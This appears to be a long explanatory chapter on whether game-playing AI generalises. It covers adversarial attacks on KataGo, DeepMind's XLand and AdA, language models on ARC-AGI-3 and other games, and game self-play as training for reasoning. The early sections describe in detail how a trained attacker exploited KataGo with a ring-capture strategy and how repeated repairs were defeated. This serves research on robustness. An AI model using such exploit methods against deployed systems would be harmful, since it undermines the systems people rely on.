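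For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies. With about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker learned to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Human amateurs could nonetheless beat the attacker.

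The attacker won by leading KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounding and capturing the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. More search made the attack less effective, but when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

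Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

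Bansal and colleagues' wrestling agents had already overfitted to their usual opponents, but those agents were not especially good at wrestling. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo to test whether great strength would remove this weakness, and found that it did not.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's rating summarises its results against the opponents it has faced. Exploitability measures the worst case, which is how much better the most damaging possible opponent does against that player than it could do against perfect play. Two perfect Go players who draw lots for colours would each win half the time. An attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. This figure is a minimum because an undiscovered attacker might do better.

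A program can beat experts and still lose to much weaker opponents. The Go program KataGo beats professionals and is an excellent training partner for them, but it loses to an opponent that those professionals, and many amateurs, would beat easily. Similarly, OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, beat a professional team in 2019. According to VentureBeat, it won 99.4% of its games against the public, but within days players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. The 99.4% was an average over all its public opponents, most of whom were not using those strategies.

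Wang and colleagues had expected a program's average strength to be an unusually good guide to its worst-case strength in Go, because the game consists entirely of attack and defence. They acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest trying the same kind of attack on strong programs for other games. Even so, one very strong program with a gap this large shows that average strength does not guarantee good worst-case performance.

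### Attempts at repair

Wang and colleagues' first attacker used a cruder trick. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. A simple rule against premature passing stopped this, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The researchers then discovered the weakness with rings by training a new attacker against the repaired program.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat a version that used a little search. But after more training, the attacker used a slightly different form of the same attack to win 47% of its games against the repaired program, which was running with enough search to play at a superhuman level.

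Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair at greater length, along with two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, a design that is less tied to small local patterns, in case the old design was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each program. For comparison, these are the attackers' results when the defending program used 65,536 steps of search per move:

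| Repair | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-written ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

All three of these attackers won by capturing rings. The rings differed in size or in the stones inside them, differences that matter little to a human defender. After nine rounds the defender could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but it had apparently learned to handle only those particular rings. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that made the December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo lost 91% of games to this attacker at a lower level of search.

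The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender used 512 steps of search, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program to resist any one known attack takes relatively little computing power. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much, so a faster way to generate them might allow a program to train against enough kinds to become secure. That is a reasonable hope, though nobody in these experiments achieved it.

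The cause remains uncertain. Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that is equally strong and plays the same way may never lead the program to explore such positions. They say training against a varied population of strategies is promising, but they did not test it. More varied training may solve the problem in Go as it did in CoinRun, but Go has the added difficulty that an opponent can look for a new weakness after every fix, while the coin has a limited number of possible locations.

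### Are people any different?

It would be unfair to expect AlphaZero's chess network to generalise in ways that chess champions don't. People specialise too. A chess champion may be a poor Go player, and grandmasters prepare for matches by studying their opponents' weaknesses.

However, the agents in these experiments failed after much smaller changes, such as another level of the same game, a moved coin, or a ring of stones on the usual board. Cobbe and colleagues state that humans generalise "seamlessly" between similar levels, but they tested no humans. The Go studies provide better evidence. Amateurs beat the attacker that beat KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues report that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo had been training on ring positions for well over a year and still lost to new versions of the attack.

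The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the agents. Someone playing CoinRun for the first time already knows that coins are usually worth having and that falling into lava is bad. The agents started with random networks and had only this one game to learn from. An agent that had already played many other games would make a fairer comparison.

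## Does training on many games produce agents that can play new ones?

In 2021, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team trained agents on many different games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, a program that could generate more games than any agent could play. The team hoped that an agent trained on enough different games could handle new ones.

### Games by the hundred thousand

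XLand generates simulated 3D worlds with walls, ramps and platforms, and scatters cubes, balls and pyramids around them. It gives each player a goal built from simple conditions, such as holding the purple cube or standing near the yellow ball. If one player's goal is to see the other and the other's is to stay out of sight, they are playing hide-and-seek. Players with the same goal have to work together. Each agent receives its goal as part of its input, so it doesn't have to guess it.

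Many randomly generated tasks are useless for training. The cube may already be in reach, or it may sit on a platform that nobody can climb. DeepMind therefore tested each task in XLand and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. As the agent improved, harder tasks passed the filter. DeepMind trained several agents side by side, copied the better ones, and had each new generation start by imitating the best agent from the previous one. By the fifth generation, each agent had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds across 200 billion steps.

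The team held some games out of training, including handwritten versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agents earned some reward in nearly every generated test task, except for a handful that were impossible even for people. That is a low bar, and when the agents had no ready solution, they often moved objects about until they happened to satisfy the goal. On some harder tasks, the agents improved greatly with 30 more minutes of training, while agents that started from scratch learned almost nothing in that time. Playing other games helped, but the new games had the same physics and the same sorts of objects, so much of this is what Chollet calls local generalisation.

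DeepMind's next system, AdA, had to learn new rules as it played. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) added rules about what happens when objects touch. For example, a ball and a pyramid might vanish and leave a cube behind, and the agent might not know this in advance. It got several attempts at each task and kept its memory from one to the next, but its network stayed fixed during the test. Training had rewarded it for its results over all the attempts, so it was useful to experiment on the first one.

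AdA comes closer than XLand's first agents to intelligence as Chollet defines it, because the test measured how fast AdA learned something new. But his definition also adjusts for prior practice, and AdA had already practiced similar tasks an enormous amount.

Two later systems use games that people actually play. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025, learned partly from recordings of people playing commercial 3D games. It follows instructions such as "chop down a tree" rather than trying to win. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* attributes SIMA 2's progress to the reasoning abilities of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, which DeepMind built into it. Game-TARS, which ByteDance researchers also described in 2025, uses a keyboard and mouse as a person would. They trained it on more than 500 billion tokens (small pieces of text and images), including a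 lot of recorded gameplay.

| System | Training | Held-out test | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents | About 700,000 generated games each | Generated and handwritten games in the same kind of world | Scored against DeepMind's own agents, not people |
| AdA | Tasks from a space of more than 10^40 | 30 handwritten tasks with unfamiliar rules | Adapted about as quickly as people |
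| SIMA 2 | Gemini, plus play in commercial 3D games | Instructions in Minecraft and the survival game ASKA | Beat its predecessor; DeepMind reported a narrower gap with people across its games as a whole |
| Game-TARS | Over 500 billion tokens | Unfamiliar 3D browser games | Close to people new to the games |

All four results come from the developers themselves. The two later systems had wider training and harder tests, but it is less clear where their ability came from, because both used models with broad general training.

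### The case that AI fails at new games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that AI was still far from being able to pick up an unfamiliar game. They wrote that language models face "almost certain failure" at games they have not seen before, according to Popular Science.

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. Reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that play one game expertly but fail when colours or positions change. Programs that plan by looking ahead, as chess programs do, are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text but few records of game positions and the actions that followed. When they succeed at a well-known game, it is often because someone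 has written software for that game to interpret the screen and manage the model's memory.

Togelius and his colleagues make an exception for programming. They see it as a kind of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback, and think models play it well because developers have trained them on it heavily.

They proposed a demanding test. A system should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on them, after about as much playing time as a person would need, which might be tens of hours for a skilled player. After updating an old game benchmark for use with language models, Togelius said of the models in an NYU Tandon interview, *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, "They absolutely suck. All of them."

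Ying and colleagues' AI GameStore allows a small version of this test, because its 100 games are simplified versions of popular titles from the same two shops. The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven language models that can read images, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played each of the 100 games for two minutes of game time. The games paused every second so the models could choose their next key presses.

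The best model scored 8.5 on a scale where the median person scores 100. That figure is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. A model that scored 1 on 35 of the games and 20 on the other 65 would have an ordinary average of about 13 but a geometric mean of 7. The models still did poorly on individual games, making almost no progress in 30–40% of them and reaching 10–30% of the human score in most of the others.

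Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason, because Ying and colleagues found much the same gap in puzzles and turn-based games, where timing matters little. The models did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. However, the only memory a model had from one second to the next was its own notes and recent screenshots and actions, so some of the failures may have come from how the researchers connected the models to the games.

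Models also did badly at a famous old game, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole problem either. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini play *Zork I*, a text adventure that began at MIT in 1977. On average they completed less than 10% of it. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got about 75 points out of 350, and giving the models instructions from the original manual made no difference. ChatGPT kept going back to open a mailbox it had already emptied. Gerrits tested no human players, so it isn't clear how well a beginner would have done within the 500-move limit.

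Models did much better when they only had to apply rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested four models on 35 games from public collections that set out each game's complete rules in a logical language. The models were given a position and a move and asked for the next position. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every detail right 95.6% of the time on average, but Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the four, did so 31.3% of the time. Accuracy fell when the models had to follow a longer series of moves.

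Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models that scored below 10 on the AI GameStore. The two studies used very different games, but a plausible reading is that the model could follow rules well once it had them, and had more trouble discovering rules from a moving picture and then using them to plan.

### A test made of unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark in March 2026 that focuses on discovering rules. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, of which 25 are public. Earlier benchmarks in the series used still puzzles with worked examples. In the new games, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. A model's instructions tell it only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

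Each game starts with an easy level so that players can learn how it works, and later levels combine what they learned earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried not to make the games resemble existing video games. They also made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind, so practising on the public set should help less.

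The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each completed level it is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by a typical person who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. The formula allows a small bonus for beating the human figure, and later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count.

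Under this scoring, a model can complete levels and get almost nothing for them, so a score of 0.5% doesn't mean it won one game in 200. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on tests in which ten people tried each game. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

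At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described behavior that fits Togelius's argument very well. In an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he said that in early tests models would mistake a new game for one they knew, such as Pac-Man, and then couldn't correct the mistake.

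That description was soon out of date. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around a model during a test, treats every company's model alike. After each move, it keeps the model's visible reply, including any notes the model chose to write, but discards the private reasoning behind it, so the model can lose track of its plan between moves.

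OpenAI drew attention to this in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model had to work out the game again after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of the early moves. OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning.

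| Model and games | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The researchers who built the harness had in effect solved part of the first game themselves.

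OpenAI's settings are different, because any developer can use them for any task. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark, but considered it fair to use general settings that are open to all customers. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with models that ran on the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which compares scores from different harnesses. For a comparison with people, the 99.9% seems fairer, because people remember what they were trying to do from one move to the next, and nobody would test them without that memory.

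Memory made a large difference to Astra's scores. With the reasoning setting at "none", it scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on OpenAI's. But better memory doesn't explain all of the progress since July. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help, even though its games were easier, and the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard harness did not come from the new settings.

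Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run on OpenAI's harness at the highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize found that once leading models have worked out how a game behaves, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, it had expected a model that solved a game to need far more exploration than a person. Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

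The way a game looks may matter as much as memory. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.40% on the private games in March, cleared every level of all five. The comparison is imperfect because some of the original puzzles depend on space and shape, and public games are easier than private ones. Still, the result suggests that part of the failure in March came from difficulty reading the grids. *ARC-AGI-3* had rejected that explanation because a model given the right handwritten strategy could play from the same grids. But such a strategy might tell the model what to look for, so this doesn't show that the model could make sense of an unfamiliar grid on its own.

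"Almost certain failure" fairly described the scores on these games in March, but by September it was wrong. The test that Togelius and his colleagues proposed is much harder. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person a few minutes, and the game waits for each move. ARC Prize stresses that the rules are fixed and the goals closed-ended, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. A commercial game may run in real time for tens of hours and involve a story and other people. Astra's score makes success at such games more likely than it looked in the spring, but agents still need to be tested on them.

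### Did the games make the models general?

The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns whether broadly trained models can play games, so it does little to show that training on games produces general ability.

XLand's agents and AdA learned to act by playing games, so their skill in unfamiliar games came from practice at other games. This is good evidence that varied game training helps with new games of a similar kind. DeepMind tested the agents only inside the simulated world, so its tests did not measure whether they had improved at tasks that are not games.

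GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are general-purpose models that people also use for writing and programming. Their scores show that such models can now learn some unfamiliar games quickly, but not that playing games made them general. The low scores on the AI GameStore and *Zork I* likewise suggest that the models of the time played poorly, and have little bearing on whether game training works.

SIMA 2 and Game-TARS fall in between, because each combines a general model with a lot of play. SIMA 2's use of Gemini is mainly evidence that general ability helps with games. Game-TARS offers some evidence that training on games also helps. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on tests based on first-person shooters, though that result only measures skill at games.

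Developers may also have trained their newest models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's sudden improvement, and considers reinforcement learning and specially prepared data plausible causes. The foundation's paper warns that a company could generate many lookalike games and train its models on them. If that happened, some of the progress would resemble XLand's, where practice on many games helped with others of the same family. The scores alone cannot settle this, because none comes from comparing a model trained on games with an otherwise identical model that was not.

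## Does playing games make language models better at other reasoning?

Training two copies of a model as large as GPT-6 Astra that differ only in whether they played games would be very expensive. Small open models make such comparisons affordable. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on mathematics and science questions, trained them on three short text games, and tested them again. The game training included no mathematics or science problems.

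Two of the games were noughts and crosses and a three-card game called Kuhn poker. In the third, Simple Negotiation, two players trade goods such as wheat and wood. The players value the goods differently, so a trade can leave both better off. But the player whose holdings gain more value wins, so this game is zero-sum too.

### One model in both seats

SPIRAL uses a single model for both players. At each turn, the prompt includes the rules, the position and which player the model is. The model writes its reasoning and then a move, and a program updates the game. The only reward is the result of the game, scored as +1, 0 or −1.

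After a batch of play, the training procedure nudges the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) in this direction:

g = Σ (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | s)

This formula is a policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. It sums over every turn by both players. In it, s is the prompt, y is all the text the model wrote in response, and π(y | s) is the probability the model gave to that text. The gradient ∇ log π(y | s) points in the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. R is the final result for the player who wrote the text, and the baseline b is that player's expected result. Training makes a player's text more likely if the player did better than expected and less likely if the player did worse.

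The baseline has to be different for each seat. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games between equally good copies and loses the other 40%. Its average result is +0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. A single baseline for both seats would be 0, because the two results always cancel in a zero-sum game. Every win would then count as +1, including the many that the first player won because it moved first. Training would reinforce ordinary play from the first seat more often than it penalized it, and do the opposite for the second seat. These effects would cancel out over a very large number of games, since a model can't make all its possible replies more likely at once, but they add a lot of noise in a batch of 128 samples.

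SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of results for each seat in each game and subtracts it from each result. In the example, a win from the first seat counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2, while a win from the second seat counts as 1.2 and a loss as −0.8. Ordinary play then averages zero in both seats. Moving first was also an advantage in SPIRAL's actual training, where the first player was winning 62.4% of games by the end.

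When Liu and colleagues trained a model without any baseline, its reasoning got shorter until it wrote almost nothing except its moves. Its average mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. A single shared baseline would probably have worked little better than none, because it would have stayed close to zero.

### A decision in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a card, and the third card stays hidden. A player can bet one more chip, and the opponent must then call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

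Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. The pot now contains three chips, and calling costs one. If p is the probability that the opponent is bluffing with the jack, then

expected gain from calling = 3p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1

Folding gains nothing, because the chip already in the pot is gone either way. So calling is better than folding if p, the chance that the opponent is bluffing, is more than a quarter. A call gains one chip on average if the opponent is bluffing half the time, and loses 0.6 of a chip if the opponent is bluffing only a tenth of the time.

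The player can't see p and has to estimate it from the opponent's habits. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. If the opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack one time in three, they will have the king in three out of every four bets. That makes p a quarter, so it makes no difference whether the player calls. If the opponent bluffs more often than that, the player should call.

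A model that learns to win this way might learn several things, and each win reinforces all of them at once. It might learn facts about the game, such as that a king beats a queen, which are no use in algebra. It might learn to list the possible cases, work out what follows from each and compare the totals, which could help with many mathematics problems. It might also pick up mundane habits, such as working until it has an answer and then writing it where the marking program checks for it.

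To look for signs of the second kind of learning, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 attempted mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are weak evidence of transfer, because people who have never played poker also solve mathematics problems case by case. In one solution that the paper gives as an example of transfer, the trained model misapplies an idea that is useful in poker. It multiplies averages as if the numbers had been picked independently, but they came from a permutation, so each pick affects the rest and the calculation is wrong.

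### How much did SPIRAL's models improve?

Test scores are better evidence than the style of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues used six mathematics benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad test of academic knowledge. These are the average scores before and after training on all three games:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
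| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The base models gained 8 to 10 points. They had learned to continue text but had not yet had the usual training in answering questions. The last two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained 2 points or less.

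Three separate training runs of the smallest model averaged 44.5, with very little variation, so chance doesn't explain the large gains. The model also improved at larger versions of its games. Its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash at five-by-five noughts and crosses rose from 5.5% to 27.3%.

The smallest model scored 43.4 after training only on poker, 41.3 after only noughts and crosses, and 40.0 after only negotiation. Training on both poker and noughts and crosses gave 41.3, lower than poker alone. Training on all three games gave the highest score, but by so little that this is weak evidence that training on a variety of games helps.

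The choice of opponent made a much bigger difference. Models that trained on poker against a fixed copy of another language model scored 29.6 or 33.4, depending on the opponent, both below the starting score of 34.0. One of them went from winning no games against its opponent to winning 62.5%, so it did learn to play. Liu and colleagues think it overfitted to that opponent. The early defeats may also have hurt, because a player that loses every game gets the same result whatever it tries.

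### How much of the gain comes from a teacher?

SPIRAL uses no teacher, but many developers start by having a small model imitate a larger one. Liu and colleagues also tried imitation, using 25,000 games that Qwen3-32B won. The smallest model scored 39.7, well above its starting score but below the 44.5 it reached through self-play.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods and used many more games. They had GPT-5 invent games based on SPIRAL's three and write the code for their rules. A second model then programmed each game independently from the same description, and the system discarded any game for which the two programs gave different results. This produced 26 new games. Including SPIRAL's three and varying the boards, rules and notation brought the total to 336 variants.

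Qwen3-32B played these games against itself, and smaller models learned to reproduce its reasoning and moves. Li and colleagues also had it produce other kinds of training material, keeping the total amount of text the same except where they deliberately removed the reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects:

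| What the small model imitated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5 |
| New games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| SPIRAL's games and the new ones | 62.5 |

The low score without reasoning shows that seeing game positions and good moves isn't enough. But it doesn't mean the reasoning added 34 points. Training on bare moves taught the model to answer immediately, which it did in 99.9% of its test answers. The three other models in the study even put most of their answers in square brackets, like moves in a game. The training damaged an ability that the original models still had.

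The comparison with non-game problems matters most. A model that imitated the teacher's solutions to these problems, which included logic puzzles, spatial puzzles and competition mathematics, gained 15.3 points, compared with 17.0 from games. So the same teacher's reasoning about ordinary problems was enough for about nine-tenths of the gain, and the best estimate of what games added is the remaining 1.7 points. Similarly, the three-game result suggests that the greater variety of games added 1.9 points.

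The games had a practical advantage, though, because they needed no answer key. The non-game material came from eight collections of problems with known answers, and Li and colleagues kept only the solutions that matched them. The model also scored higher in mathematics after imitating game play (45.7) than after imitating solutions to the problems (40.6), even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic in some of the card and trading games may have helped.

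Training on games also led to scores about 3 points higher than training on non-game problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and for GLM-4-9B, a model from another developer. For Mistral-Nemo, the weakest of the four models, non-game problems worked much better, raising its score from 43.1 to 53.7, compared with 47.9 for the full set of games. Imitating play at SPIRAL's three games left it slightly worse than before. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 32.2 to 20.1 after training on the full set of games, so game training can also make a model worse at some tasks.

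In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used a board-game network rather than a language model as the teacher. The network learns and searches much as AlphaZero does, and a program turns each search into text describing the chosen move, a rejected alternative and a likely reply. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6 after training on this text, though the gains depended on the model.

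The language model can't have learned its mathematics from the board-game network, which can't do algebra or write English. Either the game text taught the model a useful way to compare options, or the training helped it use mathematics it had already learned from ordinary text.

### Self-play after imitation

Once the small models had imitated Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues had them play against themselves. SPIRAL's running averages work well with three games that come up constantly. With hundreds of variants, a model meets each one only a few times and the averages become unreliable. GameSmith's baseline therefore borrows information from other games:

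b = (K × ȳ + κ × m) / (K + κ)

Here ȳ is the average result from K other plays of the same game from the same seat, and m is a prediction based on results from the rest of the collection. The constant κ is set to 4, so the average and the prediction count equally when there are four other plays, and the prediction counts for more when there are fewer.

With this baseline, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 62.5 to 64.9. With SPIRAL's baseline and the same games, the model reached only 62.7. On the other three models, the new method added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points. The smallest gain may not be real, because Li and colleagues took each self-play score from one of the better points in training but used the final version of every imitation model, which favours self-play. Qwen3-4B-Base's 2.4-point gain is more reliable, because that model stayed above its starting score every time they tested it.

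The larger collection also kept the games useful for training. On SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from around 10% to between 25% and 31% of games during self-play, as the models learned to avoid losing at noughts and crosses. Draws never became that common on the full collection.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A model gets the same +1 reward for winning a hand of poker whether it reasoned carefully or followed a rule of thumb. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) think this is why game training transfers less than it could. A model that folds because "the opponent bet, which usually means a strong card" has learned something that applies only to poker. They want to give more credit to a model that lists the cases and calculates an expected value.

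Their method has GPT-4 read a sample of the games and grade the reasoning, then changes the amount of credit:

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A is SPIRAL's R − b. The grade φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to one game to 1 for abstract reasoning, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning gets deeper and stays coherent from turn to turn. When ψ is zero, a win worth 0.8 keeps its full value if the reasoning was abstract and counts for nothing if it was tied to the game. Losses are scaled the same way, which is odd because a player who reasons abstractly and loses takes the full penalty, while one who loses using game-specific reasoning takes none.

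Feng and colleagues report large improvements over SPIRAL. On AMC-23, a set of 40 school competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 50% before training, 45% after their own run of SPIRAL and 60% with their method, Stratagem. They also report a gain of 10 points in programming. But Liu and colleagues had measured the same base model at 42.4% on AMC-23 and their SPIRAL model at 61.6%, slightly above Stratagem. SPIRAL's apparent decline in the newer test amounts to only two problems. Liu and colleagues' figures are steadier because they averaged 32 attempts at each problem.

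Stratagem's own evidence also suggests that ordinary self-play teaches more than rules of thumb. Five people rated the reasoning in 50 games for abstraction on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the base model 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06. Rewarding wins alone therefore made the reasoning more abstract. Feng and colleagues also found that SPIRAL gained about 18 points on another mathematics test, Minerva Math. GPT-4's grades may well improve the reasoning further, but they add another model's judgement of good reasoning, so the extra gain doesn't come from games alone.

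### Must the game be a contest?

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model by self-play on competitive games and on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They reported that the model played unfamiliar games better, and that reasoning benchmark scores rose when several models worked on the questions together. So the training games need not all be zero-sum for reasoning to improve. But answering benchmark questions better in a group is mainly a gain in reasoning, and is little evidence of how the models would treat a partner whose interests differed from theirs.

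Self-play may not be necessary either. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie and colleagues (2025) used simple visual games such as Snake to train a model that can read images. Their method, ViGaL, trains a single agent instead of a pair that improve together, but the model still got better at mathematics without any mathematics training. In SPIRAL, poker improved reasoning most when the model trained by self-play rather than against fixed opponents, but other games can apparently provide suitable challenges without an opponent that learns.

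### Was the ability already there?

Playing noughts and crosses can't teach a model the quadratic formula. If a model solves more algebra problems after playing it, the algebra must have come from its earlier training. Game training therefore draws out ability that the model already has. The objection is that it might do nothing more than this, and that almost any training would have had the same effect.

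The best evidence for the objection comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports the effects of training models on mathematics problems with deliberately useless rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits the model already had, such as working through problems by writing computer code, even though it couldn't run the code. Useless rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers.

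Much of the research on game training uses Qwen models, so this is a serious concern. But SPIRAL also improved Octothinker, a Llama-based model, by 8 points. Training against fixed opponents provides more evidence against the objection. Qwen models trained this way played the same poker with the same kind of reward, yet their reasoning scores did not improve. Liu and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random, and training collapsed. A better test would keep self-play unchanged but choose at random which player gets the +1.

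Other results in SPIRAL suggest that the base model had trouble playing at all. Before training, it won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. Games between two copies of the model lasted 1.69 moves on average. Nobody can complete a line before the fifth move, so most of those games probably ended with an illegal move or an unreadable answer.

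Results from a dice game called Pig support the same point. The base model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini. After practising only noughts and crosses, it won 97.6%, the same as a version with ordinary training in following instructions. Noughts and crosses has no dice, so the model is unlikely to have learned much about risk from it. It more likely learned to read the rules and give a usable answer, which would also raise its score on a mathematics test.

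Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems with automatic marking. Its average on the six mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.4 to 44.6, while training on the three games raised it to 42.9. Most of the gain in both cases probably came from something the two kinds of training share, such as practice in reasoning through a problem and finishing with a clear answer, since noughts and crosses, poker and trading are unlikely to teach almost as much mathematics as mathematics problems do. This also fits the finding in GameSmith that about 1,000 games gave nearly all the benefit of imitation. That is enough to pick up a habit but seems too few to learn a subject.

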